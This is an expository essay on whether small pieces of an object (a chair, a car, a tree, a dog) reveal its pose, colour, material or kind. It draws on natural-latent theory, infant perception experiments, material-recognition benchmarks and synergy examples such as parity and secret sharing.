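The chair's pieces also share vibration and temperature, as the gear's pieces do. Temperature matters only if the observer measures it. Wentworth and Lorell define the chair's latent over the positions and orientations of its parts, which temperature barely changes, but the broader claim about pieces is not limited to those variables.

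### Conditioning on the rest

To fix this, Wentworth and Lorell suggest calling the pose a natural latent given acoustics and temperature. In the notation used here, acoustics and temperature become part of the background knowledge B. Both conditions still make sense, because an observer can apply them just as well after learning B. They add that it may then matter what the background is.

The choice of what to include in B matters first because the observer has to learn B. If the chair is at room temperature, the observer can get the temperature from a single piece. But a piece of the backrest hardly reveals how much the seat sags, so if the sag is in B, the observer also needs a measurement from elsewhere on the chair. Including the sag in Λ doesn't avoid the problem, because redundancy then requires the backrest to reveal the sag.

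Conditioning can also create dependence between independent variables. Suppose that two joints each have a 10 per cent chance of slipping when someone sits down, independently of each other, and that the chair creaks if either slips. An observer who doesn't know whether the chair creaked learns nothing about the right joint by examining the left one. But an observer who has heard a creak and finds the left joint in place knows that the right one has slipped. Given a creak, the two joints share 0.75 bits of information.

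If B includes too much, such as the exact pose of one leg, the claim becomes empty. The choice of B also affects translation between observers. If Alice conditions on the sag and Bob doesn't, they no longer make the same predictions about the pieces, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

For an ordinary chair the repair is reasonable, because vibration and bending usually move the wood by a few millimetres at most, while the chair can be anywhere in the room. Inferring the chair's position and orientation from one part depends much more on knowing the chair's shape and which piece is in view than on the repair.

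### Infants and a moving rod

The chair argument also assumes that the observer already knows which pieces belong to the chair. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* lists this among its gaps. If a scene contains several rigid objects, the essay's definition gives a single geometry for all of them together, but it should give one for each.

Shared motion is one way to sort pieces into objects. When an object slides without turning, only t changes in the rigid-body equation, so every point moves by the same amount whatever its p. An observer can notice this without knowing the object's shape or which piece is which.

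Four-month-old infants appear to use this cue. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, showed infants a black rod, 53 cm long, that slid from side to side with its middle hidden behind a block. Infants lose interest in a display they see repeatedly and look longer at something new, so the experimenters repeated the display until looking time had fallen by half. They then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two rod pieces with a gap between them. If the infants had perceived one connected rod, they should have looked longer at the two pieces.

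In the first experiment, with 16 infants in each group, looking time rose by 32.2 seconds for the broken rod and by 0.6 seconds for the complete one. In a comparison group that had seen only the top of the rod move, looking time rose about equally for the two, by 7.9 and 8.2 seconds.

The later experiments varied what moved and how the visible ends looked. The figures are average increases in looking time after the block was removed.

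| What the infants first saw | Connected object | Object with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | 0.6 s | 32.2 s |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 s | 11.7 s |
| Block moving in front of a still rod | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Rod and a mismatched shape moving together | 5.4 s | 19.6 s |

When the rod was still, the infants showed no sign of perceiving it as connected, although its ends matched in colour and lined up. In the last experiment, one visible end was a black rod and the other was an irregular red shape with black speckles, yet the infants treated them as one object when they moved together. When the rod and the block moved together, the preference disappeared, perhaps because the infants took all the moving surfaces for a single object.

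*Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth and vertical translation* (Kellman, Spelke and Short, 1986) found the same effect for rods that moved up and down or towards and away from the infant. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that the effect depends on real motion of the object, not just any displacement in what the infant sees.

These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the chair argument needs, because they test whether infants join two pieces into one object, not whether an infant can work out the pose of the whole from one piece. The preference for the broken rod was also mostly confined to the first pair of test displays. Shared motion can also mislead, since for half of the infants in the first experiment, the "rod" behind the block was two separate pieces moving in step.

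Adults use more than motion to judge whether the visible ends belong to one object. Kellman and Spelke asked ten students to rate how strongly the ends seemed connected. The students judged even the still rod to be connected, and of the displays they saw as a single object, they rated the mismatched pair that moved together lowest.

### Virtual pokes

Computer vision researchers have since turned the idea into a procedure for photographs. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) defines a Spelke segment as a group of pixels that move together when the object they show is pushed. Their model, SpelkeNet, learned from internet videos how different patches of an image tend to move.

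To find an object in a still photograph, they apply a "virtual poke". They assign a movement to one patch, specify that the camera is still, and have the model fill in the movement of every other patch. They repeat this for eight directions, with three completions for each, and average how far each patch moves in the direction of the poke. The patches whose average is above a threshold form the segment.

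A single poke doesn't determine how the whole chair moves, for the same reason that a single point doesn't determine its pose. If one patch moves to the left, the chair may be sliding or turning, and the far side moves differently in each case. People can move in more ways, since a hand can move alone or with the whole body.

The team tested the method on SpelkeBench, a set of 500 images. They had removed the outlines of backgrounds and of fixed objects such as sinks and traffic signs. When given one point on an object, SpelkeNet produced segments with an average overlap of 0.68 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. SAM2, a leading segmentation model trained on human annotations, scored 0.62. It often picked out things like printed designs, which look distinct but don't move separately.

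SpelkeNet's advantage was less clear when it had to find all the objects without being given any points. It detected fewer of them than SAM2 (a recall of 0.46 against 0.62), and its average overlap was lower (0.57 against 0.68). But SAM2 proposed many more segments that matched no object, and on a score that combines both kinds of error, SpelkeNet scored 0.38 and SAM2 0.17. In both tests, the correct answers are based on human judgements about what would move, since nobody pushed the objects in the photographs.

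Venkatesh and colleagues also found that poking a laptop or a cardboard box produces a fairly even response across the whole object, while poking cloth mainly moves the area nearby. This fits the chair argument, because one piece of a cloth gives little information about the position of the rest.

The pokes also show that shared motion can cause separate objects to be grouped as one. When the model pokes the bottom object in a stack, the segment includes everything resting on it. By this test, a cushion is part of the chair it lies on, although someone can lift the cushion without moving the chair. Mutual information can't express this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

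These models can fill in the motion in two ways. The faster method uses the image and the poke to predict each patch separately. As Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, this assumes that the patches are independent given the image and the poke, which is an assumption about mediation. The slower method predicts the patches one after another, using those already filled in. The faster method can give reasonable segments, but for people and other jointed bodies it may produce impossible motions, such as an upper arm moving in a way that doesn't fit the movement of the hand.

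*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model that comes close to the situation in the chair argument. It was trained on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. During training it is given one whole frame and a random tenth of the patches of a second, taken less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest. The first frame shows what the objects look like, and the patches from the second show how they have moved. On SpelkeBench the model performs about as well as some systems trained on labelled outlines, though slightly below SAM2. But it gets about a hundred patches from all over the second frame, so its training is closer to a test of weak redundancy than of whether one piece is enough.

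## A painted car and a living tree: colour and material read from a small piece

To work out a chair's pose from a piece of one leg, an observer has to know the chair's shape and which leg the piece came from. The observer seems to need no such knowledge to tell an object's colour. A square centimetre of a red car door looks red wherever on the door it comes from, even to someone who has never seen a car.

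Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle. Their essay on adjectives, *Interoperable High Level Structures*, adds the colour of a car, which shows in many different small parts of its body, and the genome of a tree, which a laboratory can sequence from many different small samples.

### Paint, genome and material

The bicycle example uses patches of a picture, while the car example uses pieces of the car itself and applies to "many" of them, not all. The tree example requires a laboratory because a leaf's genome isn't visible to the eye.

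Of the properties considered so far, the genome comes closest to strict redundancy. Nearly every living cell in a tree holds a complete copy of the genome, which is hundreds of millions of letters long. Unlike a small piece of a gear, one leaf therefore carries almost all the relevant information. But branches pick up a few mutations of their own as they grow, and a grafted apple tree has one genome above the graft and another below.

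A tree's genome usually identifies the individual tree, whereas thousands of cars share a colour. Bramley apple trees are an exception because growers propagated them all from a single original, so their genome identifies only the variety.

Someone who can read a car's colour or a tree's genome from any piece may still not know what that piece is made of. Manufacturers put the same red paint on steel doors and plastic bumpers, and a tree's leaves, bark and roots share a genome although they are very different materials.

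### Tyres, glass and chrome

Suppose a car is equally likely to be any of eight colours, so its colour has an entropy of 3 bits. Seeing a clean piece of the door removes almost all of that uncertainty. Seeing a piece of tyre removes none of it, because tyres are black whatever the paint. Windows and chrome also reveal little about the paint, because a window mostly shows the seats or the sky and chrome reflects the street.

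If a tenth of the pieces are unpainted, the average error is only 0.3 bits. But the claim is about *any* sufficiently large piece, and a whole tyre is large and unpainted. Larger pieces don't help until they include some bodywork.

Counting only the painted pieces does not fix the test, because choosing pieces that show the colour guarantees redundancy. Barcelona's taxis, for example, are black with yellow doors. An observer who keeps only the yellow pieces will conclude from every piece that the taxi is yellow, while one who keeps only the black pieces will conclude with equally little error that it is black, so the result depends on how the pieces were chosen and is not evidence about the taxi.

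A fair test has to choose the pieces without using their colour. The observer could take the outer body panels from the manufacturer's drawings before seeing the car. An ordinary car would then pass, and the taxi would rightly fail. The adjectives essay suggests a more general rule of dividing an object into small regions of space, because different minds may well share a concept of space. That rule doesn't depend on colour either, but the pieces would again include the tyres.

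Two pieces of the door are enough to meet the translation theorem's weaker requirement, but they don't show that the tyres carry the same information.

### Light, dirt and age

Two body panels still share information once the paint is known, because the same light falls on both, and they have usually collected the same dirt and spent the same years outdoors.

Suppose a car is equally likely to be pale grey, which reflects 60 per cent of the light, or dark grey, which reflects 15 per cent. The weather is equally likely to be sunny or cloudy, and clouds cut the light to a quarter. An observer measures the brightness of flat, matt panels that all face the same way.

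| Paint | Weather | Brightness of every panel |
|---|---|---|
| Pale grey | Sunny | 60 |
| Pale grey | Cloudy | 15 |
| Dark grey | Sunny | 15 |
| Dark grey | Cloudy | 3.75 |

An observer who knows the paint can infer the weather from one panel and then predict the brightness of the next. The panels therefore share 1 bit that the paint doesn't explain. If Λ includes the weather as well as the paint, the panels share no further information and the mediation error drops to zero.

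Redundancy is then weaker, because one panel doesn't always determine Λ. A brightness of 60 or 3.75 identifies both the paint and the weather, but 15 could mean a pale car under cloud or a dark car in the sun. A reading of 15 comes up half the time and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so H(Λ|Xi) is 0.5 bits. Looking at the rest of the car doesn't help, because every panel has the same brightness and so carries the same information as the whole car.

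Brightness is an exact natural latent for these panels, and it is the product of the paint and the weather rather than either one alone.

The lighting could instead be part of the background knowledge B. An observer who has already looked at the sky can then identify the paint from a single panel, and the paint explains everything the panels share. Colour is then an exact natural latent, but only because the observer learned about the light from something other than the car.

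Real panels show more than one brightness. The clear lacquer on a car reflects the sun without tinting it, so a highlight shows the colour of the light while the area around it shows the paint. A single curved, polished panel may therefore reveal both. But the light also varies over the car. If the bonnet is in the sun and a door is in the shade of a tree, a Λ that fully describes the lighting has to include that shade, which the bonnet doesn't reveal.

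People don't fully separate a surface from its lighting either. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) showed people computer-generated objects and asked which of two had the same material as a third. People were right 83 per cent of the time when the third object had a different shape and 77 per cent when it was under different lighting, where guessing would score 50 per cent. In another task, people compared two objects whose surfaces had identical settings for roughness and metal. They saw a difference in gloss 63 per cent of the time when only the lighting differed, against 37 per cent when only the shape did. Two panels of a parked car are under much the same light, so they can look similarly shiny more because of the sky than because of the paint.

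Age causes a smaller error that is harder to fix. Suppose that one car in five is old, and that a panel has faded with probability 0.9 on an old car and 0.1 on a newer one, independently of the other panels. Two panels whose paint is known then share 0.19 bits of information, because fading on both depends on the car's age. Adding age to Λ removes this error but introduces a larger one, because seeing one panel still leaves 0.36 of the original 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the age.

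The tree's genome doesn't explain everything its pieces share either. Two leaves of the same tree tend to turn yellow in the same week. Someone who knows the whole genome but not the date would still learn something about one leaf by looking at the other.

### Material from a patch

For over a decade, computer vision researchers have tested whether a small piece reveals its material, though mostly with patches of images rather than pieces of objects.

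In *Material Recognition in the Wild with the Materials in Context Database*, Bell, Upchurch and colleagues (2014) collected 3 million patches from photographs, mainly of interiors, and sorted them into 23 categories. Their best network identified 85.2 per cent correctly, averaged over the categories, from 97 per cent for sky to 71 per cent for plastic. One category was "painted", which would presumably have been the correct label for a car door, although it does not identify the steel underneath.

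These patches were nearly a quarter as wide as the shorter side of the photograph. Only the centre had to show the material, so a patch could often include a whole object and its neighbours. Bell and colleagues varied the width of the patches to find out how much this context mattered to the network. *Simultaneous Material Segmentation and 3D Reconstruction in Industrial Scenarios* reports a similar experiment on industrial scenes.

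| Width of patch, as a share of the image | Everyday scenes | Industrial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12% | 79.9% | 69.2% |
| 23% | 83.3% | not tested |
| 31–32% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| 47–51% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| 66–71% | 77.2% | 73.4% |

(The figures for everyday scenes come from a version of the system that also compared each point with the rest of the photograph before choosing a label.)

Accuracy falls for the widest patches, even though a wider patch contains at least as much information about the material at its centre, since an observer could ignore the edges. Both teams attribute the drop to lost detail. The system for everyday scenes resizes every patch to the same number of pixels, so a wide patch loses its fine texture. The results therefore reflect only the information those networks could use, which is less than the patches contained.

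*Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) avoids some of this loss by pooling many patches of bark. Its network identified the species correctly from 89.3 per cent of single patches 512 pixels wide, from 91.9 per cent of whole images, and from 94.9 per cent of images when it combined its answers for all the 512-pixel patches in each. A single patch is therefore usually enough to identify the species, but the error rate is about twice as high as with all the patches together.

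Schwartz and Nishino (2016), in *Material Recognition from Local Appearance in Global Context*, came closer to testing pieces. They cut patches only 48 pixels wide from inside the outlines of objects, so that the network couldn't recognise the object by its shape. It had to choose among 16 materials and was right for 63.4 per cent of pixels. They then told the network what other programs had concluded about the scene:

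| Added context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| Kind of object | 67.0% |
| Kind of place | 68.2% |
| Both | 73.0% |

Without a highlight, a small patch of an aeroplane's white body looks like any smooth white surface, and the network classifies it as metal only when given the context. Context reduces uncertainty about the material even before anyone looks at the patch. Sixteen equally likely materials have an entropy of 4 bits, and knowing the kind of place reduces this to about 2.8 bits, by Schwartz and Nishino's figures. In the notation used here, the object and the place belong to B, so an observer who can name the patch's material only by knowing that it belongs to an aeroplane has not read the material from the piece alone.

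More recent work with close-up photographs gives much better results. Beveridge and Nayar (2025), in *Hierarchical Material Recognition from Local Appearance*, photographed about 7,200 samples of 57 materials with a phone and cropped most of the images to 5-centimetre squares. Their best model named the material correctly 88.3 per cent of the time, and 94.7 per cent of the time on an easier version with 37 materials. Fano's inequality converts an error rate into an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. For the 37-material version, that limit is 0.6 bits on average, out of a possible 5.2.

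Colour accounts for only part of that success. A version of the model that scored 94.1 per cent on colour images scored 87.5 per cent on grey ones. The team also tested the best model on a different area of each sample, photographed from farther away through another lens, and it scored 87.0 per cent. This test is closer to the claim about pieces, because it checks whether the model gives the same answer for a second piece of the same thing.

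In the easier version, Beveridge and Nayar left out glass, paint, rubber and plastics because these have too little texture to recognise up close. They explain that glass mostly shows reflections and that a thin coat of paint takes on the surface structure of whatever is underneath. They also merged six metals into one category. These decisions are reasonable for testing a recognition system. But leaving out the materials that a small piece can't reveal affects the claim in the same way as removing the tyres. For a car, it would remove the tyres, the windows and the paintwork together.

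Merging categories is the less damaging of the two changes. A Λ that uses the single value "metal" for both brass and bronze is coarser than one that separates them, but a small piece can determine it more reliably.

Even a piece with plenty of texture may be ambiguous if the observer doesn't know its size. In *Scale ambiguities in material recognition*, Cheeseman, Fleming and Schmidt (2022) found images that people assign to different materials depending on how far away they think the surface is. Instructions about the distance changed people's answers, as did a familiar object added for scale. The team searched for such images deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common they are.

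### When the whole object isn't enough

A piece can fail to reveal the material because it is too small or because even photographs of the whole object don't reveal it. Zhu and Chen (2026) tested the second possibility in *VLMaterial* by giving general-purpose AI models photographs of 41 whole household objects. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL named every object correctly but identified the material of only 76, 73 and 68 per cent, respectively. One model, asked 100 times about a clear plastic cup, answered "glass" every time.

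Training a model to recognise materials helps. Lin, Yang and Zhu (2026) report in *FMMC* that GPT-4V, a model from 2023, scored 43 per cent on a test with 21 materials. Their own system, trained on more than 20,000 generated images, scored 92 per cent on another set with the same 21 materials. It first isolates the object from its background, so it also uses the whole object. Programs that isolate objects well don't necessarily recognise their materials. According to *Revitalizing Dense Material Segmentation* (2026), which uses a benchmark with 46 materials, such programs rely on shape and meaning, and need further training on labelled surfaces to recognise materials.

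As with the grey car under an unknown sky, a camera may get nearly as much information about the clear cup's material from a small piece as from the whole cup, but it cannot tell from either whether the cup is plastic or glass. The error H(Λ|Xi) is therefore large even though the shortfall is small.

### One car's red and red in general

Even if colour were a perfect natural latent over the panels of one car, that wouldn't explain what the word "red" means. The adjectives essay points out that the latent for a car is the fact that *this car* is red. An apple has its own latent over pieces of its skin. The general concept of red has to connect the two, but the mathematics doesn't make their values the same kind of thing.

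The essay offers two tentative ways to do this. One is to imagine a mixed object that is sometimes the car and sometimes the apple, with probabilities we can adjust. If a latent stays natural whatever the probabilities are, it is also natural for the car alone and for the apple alone. Its values for both objects then come from one list, which can include "red". The other way is to collect the features that reveal redness across many objects and look for a latent that they all share.

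The mixed object poses a problem if its pieces show more than colour. Suppose red cars and red apples are equally likely. An observer who sees a piece of apple skin then knows that the other pieces are apple too, so the pieces share 1 bit that redness doesn't explain. Adding the kind of object to the latent would fix this, but "red car" and "red apple" would then be separate values again. The method seems to need observations that record colour and little else. The essay leaves open whether redness should be natural before or after the observer knows the thing is an apple.

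The essay also suggests that colour may not be natural for every kind of mind. People divide the world partly by what their senses pick up, such as colour, texture, taste and warmth, and "red" is presumably a less natural concept for someone blind from birth, or for an alien or an AI with different senses. According to the essay, this is probably less of a problem for nouns, because things of one kind share so many properties that an observer would have to miss a great many of them to overlook the kind.

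The translation theorem supports this doubt, because it assumes that both observers make the same predictions about the same observations. A blind person and a sighted person can both learn a chair's pose, one by touch and the other by sight. If one of them has no observations of hue, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they share a concept of red, no matter how uniform the paint is.

Observers who both see colour can disagree too. Two paints can look identical to people but reflect different mixtures of wavelengths. If a garage resprays one door with a paint that matches the original in this way, the car still looks one colour to its owner in daylight. Most birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, so the door may not match for them. If it doesn't, redundancy holds for the owner but not for the bird, although the car and its pieces are the same.

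A second sensor can also help identify a property that is unclear from a camera image. Zhu and Chen paired a camera with a radar that estimates how strongly a material responds to an electric field, which differs between materials that look alike. In their full set of trials, the camera alone identified the material 79 per cent of the time, the radar alone 42 per cent, and the two together 96 per cent.

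## A dog: telling what kind of thing a piece belongs to

Being a dog is a property of the whole animal, unlike the redness of a car door, which every small piece of the door shares. An observer can tell that a piece came from a dog only if they already know what dogs are like and how they differ from cats, sheep and everything else.

Many properties can identify an animal as a dog, including its face, fur, bark and genome. It hardly matters which ones we compare, because sorting animals by genome gives nearly the same groups as sorting them by face and fur. Wentworth and Lorell use this to answer an old worry that, if "dog" stands for a cluster of similar things, the cluster should depend on the properties chosen. On their account, the kind is a natural latent over an animal's properties.

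A commenter objected that this is circular, since only someone who already has the concept of a dog would know to look for fur or listen for a bark. Wentworth replied that two definitions can refer to each other without being empty. Clustering programs, for example, start with a guess at which animals belong together, work out the typical properties of each group, move every animal to the group it fits best, and repeat until nothing changes. If x is the grouping and y the typical properties, then x = f(y) and y = g(x). The equations are empty only if the second is the first rearranged. Otherwise they usually have a fairly small number of separate solutions.

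Wentworth acknowledged that this leaves open which properties to compare. Similarly, we have to choose which pieces of an object to compare. People already know that faces and fur are informative.

### One atom at a time

In a comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Thane Ruthenis, a researcher on the theory of agents and their models of the world, applied the claim to single atoms. Even if every atom in an animal is labelled and the observer knows exactly how the states of all the atoms together determine the kind of animal, the state of any one atom fits a dog, a cat or an elephant. So I(Λ;Xi) is close to zero for every atom i, although the atoms together determine Λ completely. Ruthenis concluded that "this is a dog" is synergistic information, which several pieces give together and none gives alone. The exceptions are pieces big enough to see and the small sets of atoms that make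 up DNA.

A single piece can carry close to zero information about the kind of animal without carrying exactly zero, as Ruthenis noted in a footnote. If the observer examines a cube of space of fixed size, a spot near the cube's edge is more likely to contain flesh when the animal is an elephant than when it is a dog. Weak clues like this can add up. Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a dog or a cat, and each of a thousand places in its body has some feature with probability 0.55 in a dog and 0.45 in a cat, independently of the others. One place gives 0.007 bits of information about the kind, while all thousand together leave less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty. The kind then resembles the bias of the coin, which takes many flips to determine.

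Pure synergy is much more extreme. Take four independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let Λ be their parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Someone who has seen three of the bits, say 1, 0 and 1, knows nothing about the parity, because the fourth bit is as likely to make the count odd as even. Parity therefore fails even weak redundancy, by the full 1 bit. It also fails mediation, because once Λ is known, any three of the bits determine the fourth, so learning Λ creates 1 bit of dependence between them.

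Recognising a dog can't depend on every piece, as parity does, since people recognise dogs with their tails hidden. Whether "dog" behaves more like the thousand weak clues or more like parity depends on the size of the pieces, and Ruthenis's argument about atoms doesn't settle it for pieces of a cubic centimetre.

Ruthenis also considered treating the frames of a three-dimensional film of the whole animal as the pieces. Every frame shows a dog, so the kind is redundant over time, like the shape of the teacup. Ruthenis found this approach unambitious, and it leaves out the pieces of the body.

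### The 2 per cent test

Wentworth largely agreed with the objection. Strong redundancy is too strict because nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom, while weak redundancy is too lenient because the dog is still recognisable after losing far more than one atom. Wentworth suggested an intermediate condition in which an observer can recognise the dog from most random sets containing 2 per cent of its atoms. He hoped that any latent meeting this condition would also approximately satisfy some form of mediation, with an error that shrinks as the required percentage gets smaller.

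Wentworth explained in the same comment why this fails as it stands. Exclusive-or, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, can hide the kind of animal in three pieces, A, B and C, so that any two pieces reveal it but one piece alone gives no information about it. Each pair of pieces gets its own pair of bits, one in each piece, which differ for a dog and match for a cat.

| Pair | Bit in the first piece | Bit in the second piece | Comparison |
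|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | They differ, so dog |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | They differ, so dog |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | They differ, so dog |

A coin toss sets the first bit in each row, and the kind of animal then determines the second. Each piece on its own holds two random bits.

The same trick works for a thousand pieces of which any 20, or 2 per cent, reveal the animal while any 19 reveal nothing. Every set of 20 needs its own 20 bits, one in each piece, whose parity gives the answer. Each piece belongs to about 7 × 10³⁹ such sets, so it has to store that many bits. Wentworth identified this as the catch, and suggested that the claim might hold if the size of the variables were reasonably limited.

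Limiting the size of the pieces can't exclude other constructions that need far less room. Ruthenis has since brought up one of these, Shamir's scheme, a cryptographic method for dividing a secret into shares. The secret is one point on a curve that takes 20 points to determine, and each share is another point on it. With a thousand shares, 10 bits each are enough, and even a speck of tissue has far more entropy than that.

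Shamir's scheme also fails mediation badly. Given the secret, a thousand 10-bit shares would have 10,000 bits of entropy if they were independent. They have only 190, because any 19 of them and the secret determine the rest, so the mediation error is 9,810 bits.

A condition on how gradually the uncertainty falls might work better than a limit on size. In Shamir's scheme, the shares reveal nothing until the 20th, which reveals the whole secret. The thousand weak clues, which are independent given the kind, reduce the uncertainty a little at a time.

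### Which 2 per cent?

Ruthenis had tried a similar condition before and raised several further problems with it. One is that a random 2 per cent of the atoms is very different from a connected lump of the same size. Similarly, a reader needs far fewer letters to guess a book's topic if they are consecutive than if they are picked at random from the whole text. Twenty consecutive letters might include the word "photosynthesis", while twenty scattered ones show little more than roughly which letters are common. Connected pieces therefore seem the better choice, but then the observer needs some notion of which atoms are near one another.

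The size of the piece needed also depends on where it comes from. A strand of DNA is enough to identify a dog, but a much larger lump from inside its stomach may not be. Ruthenis then decided that animals were a poor example, because they have DNA nearly everywhere, and switched to a varied set of robots. A piece of a robot's long-term memory hardware can reveal what type of robot it is, but a piece of its arm may not. Similarly, a book's chapter titles reveal more about its topic than an equally long anecdote from the author's life.

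These examples make "sufficiently large" harder to interpret. If any piece above a certain size has to be enough to identify the kind, the least informative place in the object determines that size. For a dog examined by eye, that place might be in the liver, so a piece would have to extend beyond the liver into something more distinctive. For a robot with a standard arm, a piece would have to be bigger than the arm.

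Connected pieces aren't always better either. Ruthenis gives the example of a precisely built nanomachine. The position of one appendage is consistent with the machine either extracting resources or travelling fast, but three atoms from different places might be enough to tell which. The smallest version has two arms, each equally likely to be up or down. The machine is travelling if the arms match and extracting if they don't. Two atoms, one from each arm, are enough to tell which it is doing, whereas a single arm gives no information about this, even though it may be half the machine.

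The nanomachine example shows that a piece can fail to reveal what an object is *doing*. This is weaker than showing that a piece can fail to reveal the object's kind, because the nanomachine's arm might well be of a make found in no other machine, and would then identify the kind. A piece would also fail to reveal an object's kind if that kind differed from others only in how its standard components were arranged.

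### Kinds over organs

Ruthenis tentatively proposed fixing this by defining each kind of thing in terms of the things one level below it. Atoms make up molecules, molecules make up tissue, and one recognises a dog from its body parts. The lower levels also determine what counts as "nearby" and how large a piece should be at the next level. In the nanomachine, one can infer a module's state from its atoms, and the machine's state from some set of modules, even though the atoms and the machine's state are not related so simply.

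How much this helps depends on how the errors combine. Write K for the kind of animal, O for what one of its organs is like and X for a piece of that organ. Then

H(K|X) ≤ H(O|X) + H(K|O)

If a piece leaves 0.1 bits of doubt about the organ, and the organ leaves 0.1 bits about the kind, the piece leaves at most 0.2 bits about the kind. These bounds add in the same way over any number of stages. So if a single piece were enough at every stage, a single atom would be enough to identify the dog. It isn't, so at least one stage must require several pieces together.

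The hierarchy therefore shows at which level the synergy occurs, but doesn't remove it. In a dog, much of the synergy is between atoms and tissue, so it doesn't affect a claim about pieces of a reasonable size. In the two-armed machine, the synergy is at the top level, so no piece from within one arm is enough to tell what kind of machine it came from.

In September 2025, Ruthenis published a fuller version, in which "dog" is a natural latent over features such as DNA, skull shape, the sounds the animal makes and the way it thinks. Each feature is itself synergistic information about smaller things. Ruthenis adds that a dog's head doesn't prove that a dog is present, because it could belong to a statue or an artificial chimera. An observer can infer "dog" from the head, the DNA or any of the other features alone only if they already know that this is an ordinary animal.

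Here, "ordinary animal" is part of the background knowledge B. This seems a modest requirement compared with knowing which chair leg is in view, since nearly every living head that looks like a dog's belongs to a dog. But it means the observer knows part of the object's identity before examining the piece, and telling a dog from a cat is much easier than telling it from everything else in the world.

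The fuller version also has two problems, both of which Ruthenis acknowledged. The procedure looks for a latent over every subset of the variables, and even thirty variables have more than a billion subsets. It also counts some information twice. Two independent bits and their parity have 2 bits of entropy in total, but the procedure counts 3. One commenter proposed ignoring synergy and accepting an approximate result. Ruthenis rejected this, arguing that synergy is too large a feature of reality to leave out. In a progress update on the funding site Manifund, Ruthenis gave a 50 per cent chance of working out the necessary theory within 2027.

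### Choosing the pieces first

Another suggestion from the comments on Ruthenis's work does not use levels. A latent counts as redundant over a chosen collection of sets of pieces if each set in the collection determines it. Under strong redundancy every set contains one piece, and under weak redundancy every set contains all the pieces but one. For "dog", the collection would be all the sets of atoms from which an observer can tell that the animal is a dog. Latents can then be compared by how many sets determine them and how small those sets are.

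This language is convenient and covers the 2 per cent test, the book and the nanomachine. But collecting only the sets that reveal a dog guarantees redundancy, just as keeping only the painted pieces of the car did. A real test needs a rule for choosing pieces that doesn't mention dogs, such as "every connected region of at least 100 cubic centimetres". A test like that can fail, and this one may well fail for someone who can only look at the pieces, because a piece of that size could come entirely from the liver of a large dog.

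The translation theorem requires at least two sets that don't overlap, such as the head and the hindquarters. Suppose instead that X1 and X2 together determine Λ, and so do X2 and X3. Both sets contain X2, so even given Λ they share whatever Λ leaves unexplained about X2. Only a latent that determines X2 could make them independent.

It would also help to know how much of the information is synergistic. *Shannon invariants* (2025) describes partial information decomposition, a framework that divides what several sources reveal about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic information. With two pieces there are four terms: what both pieces give, what only the first gives, what only the second gives, and what they give only together. Three pieces need 18 terms and six need 7,828,352. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure redundancy among more than two sources, so there is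 no standard way yet to calculate the synergy among a dog's pieces.

### Fragments of photographs

Experiments on photographs give a better idea of how much of something an observer has to see. They use patches, which show only surfaces and can include the background.

In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues searched for the smallest patches that people can name. They began with 50-pixel-wide pictures of ten kinds of thing. At every step they either cropped a patch by a fifth or lowered its resolution by a fifth, and showed the result to people who hadn't seen the earlier versions. More than 14,000 people took part online. The search ended at patches that at least half of the viewers could name, but whose smaller versions could each be named by fewer than half. These patches averaged about 15 pixels across, so they had roughly 9 per cent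 as many pixels as the original pictures.

Each picture contained several minimal patches in different places, so information about the kind of thing was somewhat redundant. But the team found these patches by searching for ones that worked, which supports the claim that *some* small pieces reveal the kind, not that any piece does. Losing a thin strip along one edge could also turn a patch that most people named correctly into one that hardly anyone could. Within a minimal patch, people seem to depend on several features together, which looks more like synergy than like many weak clues.

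Two well-known experiments on neural networks are out of date as measures of what machines can recognise, but they remain useful because their designers controlled what the networks could see. Both used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand kinds of thing.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a network that processes small patches of a picture separately and adds up the evidence, ignoring where the patches lie. The correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked for 87.6 per cent of photographs with patches 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5 per cent with patches 17 pixels wide. The photographs were 224 pixels wide, so each larger patch covered 2.2 per cent of the area, almost exactly the share in Wentworth's test.

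The network had access to the whole photograph, so we can infer little from its accuracy about what a single patch reveals. We can infer more about synergy. A network that only adds up separate evidence can't detect synergistic combinations such as the parity of two distant patches, so it would have failed if "dog" depended mainly on them. Individual patches contained most of what it needed, as weak or strong clues, many of them textures. Some clues weren't on the object. For example, the network recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, partly by the fingers of the anglers holding it.

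*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), by Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, came closer to the test with random subsets. A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into squares and compares each with all the others. The team deleted 80 per cent of the squares at random, leaving about 39 of 196, and the best network still identified the right kind 60 per cent of the time. By Fano's inequality, the remaining squares left at most 5 of the original 10 bits of uncertainty on average. The result is respectable, but the remaining squares made up a fifth of the picture, ten times as much as 2 per cent, and came from all over it.

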